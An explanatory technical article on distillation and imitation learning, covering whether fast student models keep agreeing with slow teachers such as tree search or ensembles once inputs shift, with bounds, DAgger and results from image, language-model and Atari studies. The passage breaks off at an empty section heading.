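# Does a fast model trained to copy a slow reasoner still agree with it in new situations?

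## What it means for a fast model to agree with a slow one

Some computer systems reach an answer slowly. A chess program searches through possible continuations of the game, and a language model can write pages of reasoning before it replies. Engineers often use such a system to train a fast model that answers directly. The slow system answers many example inputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the fast model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its outputs are close to those answers. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. When the outputs are moves or actions, researchers call the fast model a policy.

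Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trace the idea of training a fast model to copy a slow one to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which tuned a simple scoring formula so that its score for a position matched the result of searching a few moves ahead. AlphaGo Zero, Google's 2017 Go program, did much the same with a large neural network. The usual reason for training a fast copy is that a device such as a phone or an industrial controller may lack the time or computing power to run the slow system. The fast model learns to match the slow one on the training inputs, but its users care about the inputs that come afterwards. Whether the two models still agree on those depends on what counts as agreement and on how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

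### The expert iteration loop

In some schemes the student also improves its teacher. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named one such scheme expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. Their slow system, the "expert", is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It plays out thousands of continuations from a position, spends more of them on moves that have done well so far, and finally picks the move it has explored most. Their fast policy, the "apprentice", is a neural network that outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. One round of the loop runs as follows:

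1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from those games.
2. The expert searches from each position, with 10,000 simulated continuations in the basic Hex set-up, and records how it divided them among the moves.
3. A new apprentice trains on these pairs of position and search result.
4. The program builds a new expert around the new apprentice, and the next round begins.

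In step 4 the search adds a bonus to each move's score, proportional to π/(n + 1), where π is the apprentice's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. The apprentice therefore influences the search most at the start, and less as results accumulate. Search with a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against plain search, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave plain search a win rate of only 56%. Iterated amplification, a proposal for training safe AI systems, alternates in the same way but uses many calls to a model in place of the tree search.

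Step 3 needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the teacher gives probability p(a) to each possible answer a, and the student gives it q(a), the loss on that input is

−Σ p(a) log q(a),

and training lowers the average of this loss over the training inputs. The loss is smallest when q equals p. It differs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so minimising one also minimises the other. For Hex, p(a) can be the share of simulations that the search spent on move a. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, whose *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) popularised training on a teacher's full set of probabilities, remarked that a small model typically cannot match them exactly. And because the loss is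 an average, a low value is compatible with large errors on rare inputs.

### Agreement, accuracy and regret

Agreement, or fidelity, is how often the student's output matches the teacher's on the same input. Accuracy is how often a model's output is correct. Suppose a teacher answers 95% of a set of questions correctly and its student 90%. If they never get the same question wrong, they differ on 5% + 10% = 15% of the questions and agree on 85%. If the student repeats all the teacher's mistakes and gets another 5% of the questions wrong, they agree on 95%. With these accuracies, agreement could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

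Even a high agreement rate may reflect little copying, because two competent systems agree whenever both are right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) calculate how often two unrelated systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both succeed or both fail on the same item as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If the accuracies are 95% and 90%, the result is 86%. They then rescale the observed rate so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In this example, an observed rate of 93% would score 0.5. When they compared image-recognition networks with people on line drawings, and on pictures whose texture contradicted their shape, the score was close to zero.

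In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) guard against the same confusion by training a control student, using the same procedure, from an unrelated teacher. If the control student matches the original teacher as often as the teacher's own student does, the match comes from general competence at the task.

The correlation between agreement and accuracy varies across studies. When student and teacher had the same design, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between the student's agreement with its teacher and the accuracy it gained from distillation, though agreement always stayed below 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and student performance for language models on mathematical and common-sense reasoning tasks.

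Regret is how much worse the student's choice is than the teacher's, by the measure of success that matters. If that measure is accuracy, the student in the example has a regret of 5 points whether it agrees with its teacher on 85% of the questions or on 95%. In a game, choosing a different but equally good move adds no regret.

In their Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move that the search chose, and another on the full division of search effort among the moves. The single-move network failed to predict the search's choice in 47.0% of positions and the full-division network in 47.7%. Yet the full-division network was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough to win about 57% of games between the two. They attribute the difference to the full-division network's loss, which penalizes confusing two moves only lightly when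 the search had split its effort between them. After training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, the full-division network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to copy, so its regret was about zero.

The teacher changes during expert iteration, so regret has to be measured against the current teacher. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) ran expert iteration on Hex with a search that adjusts the network's own move probabilities during play instead of growing a tree. Early in training, this search was 466 Elo points stronger than the network alone. The lead was down to 198 points halfway through training and 166 at the end.

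A designer can also train for low regret directly. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), which covers fast models that stand in for slow numerical solvers, describes both this and training for agreement. A regression loss trains for agreement by penalising the distance between the model's answer and the solver's. An objective-based loss scores the model's answer by the quantity the solver is designed to minimise, so a different answer of equal quality carries no penalty. For one-off decisions, average regret cannot exceed the disagreement rate multiplied by the largest regret from a single disagreement. Even a 1% disagreement rate may be far too high if one wrong action can shut down a plant.

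### Agreement on every input and agreement on average

Tsilivis and colleagues give the strictest standard. They start with a model and a slow procedure that calls the model, perhaps many times, without changing its weights. The procedure might be a tree search that the model guides, or the writing of a chain of thought (the intermediate text a language model produces before its answer). A model of the same class with different weights *internalises* the procedure if it gives the same output on every possible input and takes less time on each. A language model that had internalised its chain of thought would immediately give, for any prompt, the final answer it used to reach after many steps.

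Training rarely aims to meet the strict definition of agreement. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to match the search on positions from self-play, a tiny fraction of all legal positions. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to absorb their own reasoning steps, and these models also fell short of the strict definition.

Agreement is usually measured on average. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) measures how often a student g disagrees with a teacher f by the probability that g(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn from a fixed source of inputs. Reaching this kind of agreement can take few examples. If students from one countable class can in principle match every teacher from another as closely as desired, then a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to bring the disagreement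 rate down to ε with probability 1 − δ. For 1% disagreement and 99% confidence, that is about 460 examples times a constant, however large the models are. The theorem doesn't limit how much computation it takes to find the student, and its guarantee covers only inputs from the same source.

Tsilivis and colleagues use a looser standard in an appendix, requiring only that the fast and slow systems have nearly the same average error. Two systems that each fail on a different 10% of questions have the same average error, but they disagree on 20%.

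### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. For example, a network trained on positions from games between strong players may later be given positions from beginners' games. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines covariate shift as the case where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. When a fast model copies a fixed slow system, a change in the distribution of inputs is a covariate shift, because the slow system would treat a given input the same way wherever it came from.

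Let Q be the distribution of training inputs, P the distribution of new ones, and D the set of inputs on which student and teacher disagree. The disagreement rate was Q(D) in training and becomes P(D) in use. The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap, over all sets of inputs, between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set. Since D is one of those sets, the disagreement rate can change by at most this distance:

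|P(D) − Q(D)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of this type but point out two weaknesses in the distance it uses. Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes the worst case over all sets, including sets on which no model under consideration would err. They replace it with a distance that counts only the sets on which two models of a chosen class can disagree. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate this new distance if the class has limited complexity, but for distillation the class must contain the slow system as well as the student.

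Another bound uses the density ratio r(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more common the input x has become. The average error on new inputs equals the average error on old inputs with each input weighted by its ratio, an identity on which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) builds. If each disagreement counts as one error, it follows that

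P(D) = Σ r(x) Q(x), summed over x in D, ≤ r_max · Q(D),

where r_max is the largest ratio.

If a student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of training inputs, and a shift makes no input more than 20 times as common as before, disagreement can rise to at most 20%. It reaches 20% if every input in that 1% becomes 20 times as common. If the other 99% shrinks evenly to 80%, the total variation distance is 0.19, so the total variation bound is also 20% (1% + 19%). The two bounds differ for a student that disagrees on only 0.01% of training inputs. Under the same shift, the ratio bound, which is 20 times the training disagreement, falls to 0.2%, while the total variation bound is still 19.01%. More accurate copying on the training inputs therefore gives a stronger guarantee of agreement on the new ones, provided the maximum ratio is modest. Both bounds describe the worst case, and the actual disagreement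 may be much lower.

Neither bound helps with inputs that had zero probability in training. Their density ratio is infinite, so the ratio bound gives no limit on disagreement. If such inputs make up 30% of the new ones, the total variation distance is at least 0.30, and the total variation bound allows disagreement on all of them. The training loss does not depend on what the student does on these inputs, so two students with identical losses can differ on every one. An input can be missing from the training set without having zero probability. For example, the training source could have produced a new Go position from an ordinary game, so guarantees about average disagreement still cover it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* reports that a large portion of existing work assumes the density ratio is either bounded, which rules out zero-probability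 inputs, or known exactly.

A student can also fail on new inputs that look very close to the old ones. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place training points at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all labelled 0, and new points at the even multiples, all labelled 1. One fixed rule assigns all the labels. A student that can only choose a cut-off, with 1 below it and 0 above, fits the training points perfectly by answering 0 almost everywhere, but is then wrong on nearly all the new points. The same happens if the new points have some very small probability in training, which makes the density ratio finite but enormous.

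Whether a student agrees with its teacher on inputs unlike those it was trained on depends on how it computes its answers. If it carries out the teacher's computation in a faster form, it can keep agreeing on these inputs. It may instead rely on a shortcut, a different computation that gives the teacher's answers on the training inputs but may not give them elsewhere.

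## Image classifiers: students that could match their teacher and do not

Image classification involves no planning or sequence of actions, so it is the simplest setting for checking whether a student can match its teacher. Stanton and colleagues often tested self-distillation, in which student and teacher have the same architecture. A perfect match is possible in this case, because a student with the teacher's weights would give the same answers. The researchers also used ensembles as teachers. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, and is slower than its student because every member must process each image.

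On an easy task, distillation worked as expected. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, and it classified about 85% of test images correctly. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 more images of handwriting. It then agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it had copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes too.

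Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. With a ResNet-56 (a 56-layer network of a widely used type) as both teacher and student, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the student's training set. With an ensemble of five such networks as the teacher, the best figure was about 86%. The results were similar on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and on a text task, judging whether film reviews are positive:

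| Task | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| Film reviews | 1 network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 5 networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Limited student capacity does not explain these gaps. They also appear in self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher, and when Stanton and colleagues doubled the depth of a student copying an ensemble, agreement rose by only 2 to 3 points.

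### More data and different data

Perhaps the student had not seen enough of the teacher's answers to predict its answers on other images. Stanton and colleagues tested this by varying the images on which a student learned to copy the five-network ensemble. Ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5% agreement when they softened the teacher's probabilities to give less likely categories more weight in training. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave the highest agreement, at 86%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered agreement.

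They also tested whether the student was being trained on the wrong images. A teacher is unusually confident on its own training images, so its answers there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones. They split CIFAR-100 in two, trained the teacher on one half, and trained students on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the half the teacher had not seen agreed with it more often than those trained on the teacher's half, but were less accurate. The best agreement was still only about 85%.

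The control students, which had copied an unrelated teacher, often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the measured agreement came from general competence. Distillation can transfer more than that. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), students learned to identify what produced a spray of particles in a collider. Distillation reduced the KL divergence between teacher and student in all 30 pairings, by more than half on average, compared with training the same student without a teacher. Where a student trained alone outperformed the teacher, distilling that student pulled its predictions towards the teacher's mistakes.

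### Disagreement on the training images

A student that fails to match its teacher on its training images is unlikely to match it on new ones. Stanton and colleagues found this failure with a smaller network, a ResNet-20 trained to copy another ResNet-20. The two agreed on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the training set and on 83.3% after 5,000, but the last 4,000 passes added only about 2 points. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, reduced agreement.

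The researchers then gave the student a head start. They set its initial weights to

λ · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights).

With λ at 0.25 or less, training settled on a solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%. A matching solution therefore existed, but training found it only when the student started close to the teacher's trained weights. Starting from the teacher's untrained weights did not change agreement. When the teacher is a tree search or a network of a different design, the student cannot start near the teacher's trained weights because it cannot copy them.

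Training on more varied images can make a student agree with its teacher less on the training images but more on test images. When the researchers combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes in self-distillation, agreement on the altered training images fell to 60%, but agreement on test images was higher than with some milder alterations that had produced closer agreement in training.

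Much longer training may help. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, gave teacher and student identical crops of each image, blended images aggressively, and trained for up to a million passes over small datasets. The student's accuracy eventually reached the teacher's on all four small and medium-sized datasets. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 82.3%, against 83.0% for a teacher that needs roughly ten times as much computation. However, they measured accuracy rather than agreement, and two models with those ImageNet accuracies could agree on as few as 65% of images. Stanton and colleagues tried many of the same techniques and found that the student's accuracy improved but its predictions still differed substantially from the teacher's.

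### How a student can beat the teacher it fails to copy

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would be equally accurate, so the self-distilled students that did better must have been right on some images their teachers got wrong. In the ImageNet case, student and teacher disagreed on 14.5% of test images, and the student was half a percentage point more accurate. It can have corrected the teacher on at most 7.5% of images, and if it corrected that many, it also got 7.0% wrong that the teacher had right.

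*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) found that these departures tended to exaggerate the teacher's high or low confidence. For each image or text, the paper compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's preferred answer. In image tasks, the student was often even less confident than the teacher when the teacher's confidence was low. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident when the teacher's confidence was already high. The pattern also appeared in self-distillation.

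Their explanation starts from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the loss. In linear regression, the training data can be divided into independent directions of variation, each with a strength λ (unrelated to the λ above). After training for a time T, the teacher has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of whatever the labels contain along that direction, so it learns strong patterns first. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, in which the weak patterns have already shrunk, and its own training shrinks them again. After a time t, the student has fitted

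(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT)).

If the teacher has fitted 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, a student trained for the same time fits 98% of the strong pattern but only 25% of the weak one. The proof covers linear regression, and the researchers observed the same tendency in small neural networks.

Losing weak patterns helps when they are mostly noise. Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels. The teacher had low confidence in those labels, the student had even less, and the student was about 3% more accurate than the teacher, which had the same architecture. Losing weak patterns hurts when the teacher has not yet learned something useful. Distillation improved the student when the teacher had fitted all of its training labels, but made the student worse when the teacher had fitted only half of the dataset. This account predicts that student and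 teacher will disagree more on new inputs that depend more heavily on the weak patterns.

### Language models: better answers without the same reasoning

Much larger models show a similar gap between how well a student performs and how closely it copies its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* tests students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 14 reasoning tasks, six on mathematics and eight on common sense. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved the smallest of the Alibaba Qwen models tested by 10.4% on mathematics and 7.8% on common sense. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2% and 1.9%.

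On the mathematical tasks, the researchers measured agreement on final answers and used BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, to measure the similarity of the written reasoning. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each measure and student performance. Agreement correlated negatively with performance on all six tasks, from −0.09 to −0.63, though only two of the correlations were clearly distinguishable from zero. The correlations for similarity of reasoning ranged from −0.25 to 0.01. "Performance" here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, since it falls as models get larger, whereas raw accuracy would normally rise.

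BLEU would give a low score to a sound argument in different words. A second measure, based on numerical representations of sentence meaning, ranked the students almost identically, but it also compares the texts without checking whether the steps are logically the same. The teacher's outputs mattered even though students did not reproduce them closely. When the researchers added heavy random noise to one teacher's outputs, its student's score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

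### Equal on familiar inputs, different on new ones

High agreement on held-out inputs, those from the training source that the student did not train on, does not show how the student will behave elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They give the example of an epidemic model in which infections first grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days fits as well as 0.4 with 5 days, since both give 0.2, but the later course of the epidemic differs. In their simulation, two models fitted the early data identically but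 predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Researchers can look for underspecification in neural networks by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. They check that the resulting models score about equally on held-out data, then run stress tests. A stress test may compare results across subgroups, use inputs from a different source, or alter a feature that should not affect the output and check whether it does. If the models' results vary much more on the stress test than on the held-out data, the training procedure does not reliably determine the behaviour being tested.

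Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy did little to predict which networks would do best on the pixelated images. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 50.9% of its images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet images from the categories the two collections share. Disagreement was lower for a larger model first trained on 300 million images, but it still rose from 9.4% on ImageNet to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

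These networks learned from labels, without a teacher. But if two distilled students of the same teacher also disagreed with each other on 50.9% of inputs, at least one of them would have to disagree with the teacher on more than 25%. A teacher's full probabilities contain more information than labels and could make students more alike, though the ImageNet figures suggest the effect may be slight. Across the full ImageNet test set, two independently trained ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of images, while Stanton and colleagues' distilled ResNet-50 disagreed with its teacher on 14.5%. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different training settings.

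### Measuring agreement after a shift

Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, measured disagreement between student and teacher directly. Their teacher was a large version of CLIP, a model trained on a vast range of captioned images, and their student was a much smaller network. In one experiment, the models classified celebrity photographs as male or female. The student's training set contained only young blond women and older men who were not blond, while the test set contained every combination of age, hair colour and sex. Of the 2,351 test images on which student and teacher disagreed, 96% belonged to combinations absent from training. The student was right 53% of the time on its worst combination, compared with 92% for the teacher on its own worst combination.

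A second experiment used waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, but half of the test images reversed this pairing. Those reversed images accounted for 94% of the disagreements between student and teacher. On the whole test, the teacher scored 96.9% and the student 56.5%. A classifier that used only the background would score 50%, so the student had apparently learned to rely on the background.

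Small changes to the input can also make a student behave differently from its teacher. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, tested small models distilled to detect duplicated or vulnerable program code. The students were about as accurate as their teachers on ordinary code. The researchers then renamed variables and functions to mislead the models, without changing what each program did. In the worst case, the student's performance fell nearly four times as far as the teacher's. Because the new names were chosen to mislead, this result is weak evidence of how often ordinary renaming would have the same effect. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a preserved test score should not be the default evidence that distillation has succeeded.

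Popp and colleagues used disagreement between teacher and student to find better training examples. They had an image generator alter training pictures until the teacher was confident of the right answer and the student was not, then trained a new student on both real and generated images. Accuracy on the worst combination in the celebrity task rose from 53% to 88%. In the bird task it rose from 13% to 40%, compared with 94% for the teacher.

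## Atari players: small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A game player's moves affect which situations it faces next, whereas an image classifier's answers don't affect the next image. If a student plays differently from its teacher, it can reach situations that never came up while the teacher was playing. The student then causes its own distribution shift, even when the game is the same in training and in use.

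In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues trained networks to play seven Atari games by copying a slow planner called UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the game console, so it could read the game's exact state and simulate the result of any sequence of actions. Before most moves, it simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 300 steps, favoring actions that had earned high average rewards or had rarely been tried. The planner took seconds to choose an action, while the network took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

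The network's input was only the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Two games can look identical for four frames while the console's memory differs, and the planner may then choose different actions in each. Perfect agreement with the planner may therefore have been impossible, however well the network was trained.

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of training:

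- Regression: the planner played each game 800 times, and the network learned to predict the planner's estimate of the value of every action.
- Classification: the planner again played 800 times, but the network learned to predict only the action the planner chose.
- Interleaved: the planner played 200 times and a network learned to predict its choices. That network then played 200 games itself, with 5% of its actions random, while the planner worked out what it would have done at each point. A new network trained on all 400 games, and the process continued until there were 800.

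The researchers added the interleaved method because they suspected that the other two trained the network on the wrong inputs, the ones that arise when the planner plays. In the games behind the average scores below, every player took a random action 5% of the time.

| Game | Planner | Regression | Classification | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 2,405 | 5,342 | 5,388 |
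| Breakout | 406 | 143 | 175 | 215 |
| Enduro | 788 | 566 | 558 | 601 |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 12,755 | 11,574 | 13,189 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 1,024 | 2,273 | 2,701 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 441 | 672 | 670 |

The classification and interleaved networks trained on the same number of games, so the difference between their scores comes from which system played those games. Interleaving raised the student from 70% to 83% of the planner's score in Seaquest and from 43% to 53% in Breakout, with smaller gains in Enduro and Q*bert and little difference in the other three games. In Space Invaders, both students scored less than 30% of the planner's score, so most of the gap between them and the planner must have another cause, such as the information missing from the four frames.

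When Guo and colleagues also doubled the number of games for Enduro, the classification network gained 23 points and the interleaved network gained 69. All these figures are scores, so they measure regret. Guo and colleagues did not report how often the student and the planner chose the same action.

### How one error leads to others

Four years earlier, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had shown that a student's regret can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a game lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The student chooses a different action from the teacher with average probability ε in the states the teacher visits.

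Until its first error, the student sees only states that the teacher could have reached. The chance that it makes an error at some point is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is εT. After the first error it may be in a state that the training data never covered, and in the worst case it then does as badly as possible on every remaining step. That costs at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

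εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the bound is 4, or a fifth of the maximum possible cost. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the expected cost would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. A student can reach the bound if it has a 20% chance of an error on the first step and no chance of one later. Its average error rate is still 1%, but if that first error ruins the whole game, the expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4.

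Suppose instead that the student has a 1% chance of an error at every step. Its chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰ = 82%. The chance that it has left the teacher's path by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these chances over the 20 steps gives an expected loss of 1.97 steps, about 10% of the game. With the same 1% error rate on the teacher's states, the expected loss in a 100-step game is 37% of the game.

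This calculation assumes that the student never recovers. In many tasks it can, if its training has covered what to do after an error.

### DAgger: asking the teacher about the student's states

To provide that training, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

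1. The teacher plays, and the algorithm records each state together with the teacher's action.
2. A student trains on these pairs.
3. The student plays, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
4. The teacher gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
5. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 5, then returns the student that does best in validation. Guo and colleagues' interleaved method is a special case of this algorithm. Language-model researchers call this kind of training on the student's own outputs "on-policy distillation."

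The analysis of regret now uses a different error rate. Let ε be the average probability that student and teacher disagree on the states that the *student* visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a game in which the student plays the first few steps and the teacher plays the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the teacher's actions with one of the student's. The two actions differ with probability ε on average, and a difference costs at most u. After T such changes the student is playing the whole game, so its regret is at most

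uεT.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 20, this gives a bound of 0.2 if u = 1 and 0.6 if u = 3. If one wrong action can ruin the entire game, u is 20 and the bound is 4 again. The regret is therefore on the order of εT only when u does not grow with the length of the game. This happens if the teacher can get back to a normal state within a few steps, as a driver can after drifting towards the edge of a lane but not after going off a cliff.

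Ross and colleagues also proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, DAgger finds a student whose error on its own states is nearly as low as that of the best single student on all the states collected. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which some simple models have but deep networks don't. Even the best student may have a high error rate, because it has to handle both the teacher's states and the states that follow from errors.

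Their experiments used simple linear models. In a kart-racing game, a student copied a human driver on a track the kart could fall off. When the student trained only on the human's laps, adding more laps did not improve its performance, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the student never fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner with access to the game's internal state, much like the Atari planner. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance. A student trained only on the planner's games often ended up pressed against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and stayed there. DAgger students eventually learned to escape this position because the planner had labelled it. They travelled 2,980 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The distance rose to 3,030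 when the planner kept control for half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Sharing control may have helped because early students otherwise filled the data with near-identical states in which Mario was stuck.

The benefit is smaller when a student's errors have little effect on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a model to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue. It identified 83.6% of letters correctly when trained with the true previous letter and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which an earlier mistake could not change.

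DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any state the student reaches. A planner with an emulator can do this, but it takes more computation. People find it harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human experts struggle to correct a robot when control keeps switching between them and the student. A variant called HG-DAgger instead lets the expert decide when to take over.

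### When copying the teacher's own games is enough

The εT² bound applies to a student with a given error rate, but does not determine what that rate will be after training on a given number of the teacher's games. Training on the teacher's games alone is called behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain assumptions a student trained this way can avoid the penalty for longer games, without asking the teacher about the states the student reaches.

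The student must train with log loss, −log q(a), which is the cross-entropy loss for a teacher that gives a single action a. Let n be the number of games the teacher played, R the highest possible total reward in a game, and |Π| the number of different policies the student could learn. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's regret is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

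This formula does not include the length of the game. For a million possible policies, about 1,530 games are enough to keep regret below 10% of R with 99% confidence, whether a game lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

The proof considers whole games instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that student and teacher disagree at least once during a game. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, so regret is at most Rρ. They follow the same path until their first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever of them is playing. This means ρ can be measured on the teacher's games and applied to the student's without correcting for distribution shift. The log losses in one game add up to minus the log of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's entire sequence of actions. Minimising that total fits the student to whole games, and standard results on maximum likelihood then limit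 ρ to 8 log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

This is compatible with the earlier calculation. A student with a 1% chance of error per step has ρ = 18% in a 20-step game and 33% in a 40-step game. Foster and colleagues' limit on ρ stays the same for longer games, so the student's error rate per step has to fall as games get longer. That is plausible if every step is another example of the same policy, since a longer game then contains more training data.

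The result depends on these assumptions:

- The student can represent the teacher's policy exactly.
- The teacher always chooses the same action in the same state. If it chooses at random, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, and in the worst case the number of games needed grows with T² when every step can earn a reward. Asking the teacher about the student's states does not remove this worst case.
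- The student uses the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and DAgger can have an advantage.
- The total reward R does not grow with the length of the game. If it does, regret can grow in proportion to T, though not to T².

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Beam Rider, one of the seven games in Guo and colleagues' experiment. They used self-distillation with a trained network as the teacher, so the first assumption held. They rescaled the rewards to keep the teacher's average at 1. Regret fell slightly as they lengthened the game from 50 to 300 steps. It rose with length in another task, in which a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute the rise to the task itself, because longer strings require a more complex policy.

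The Atari planner probably violated the first assumption, since it used information that the four frames did not contain. Guo and colleagues trained their classification network to assign probabilities to the planner's actions, which is normally done with log loss. Interleaving still helped in four of the seven games.

Some error remains when no available student matches the teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this misspecification error and points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. If the best available student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of steps, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary classification again contains a term of order RTε, which is εT² when every step can earn a reward of 1. They avoid the factor T only by assuming that some student is close to the teacher over entire games, which is a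 stronger condition than a low error rate per step. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes later analyses in which errors again accumulate when no available student matches the teacher.

Student-driven data can also help in very short games. Foster and colleagues construct a game of two moves with N possible first moves, half of them good. The teacher picks a good one at random, which guarantees the reward. After a bad first move, only one of two second moves earns the reward. The teacher's games never include this situation, so a student that has only those games must learn which first moves are good, and that takes a number of games proportional to N. A student that can query the teacher can instead play first moves at random until it makes a bad one, then ask for the right second move. Seven games are enough for this with 99% probability, whatever N is. From then on the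 student earns the full reward every time, even though it never learns to copy the teacher's first move.

### Student-driven data on unseen levels

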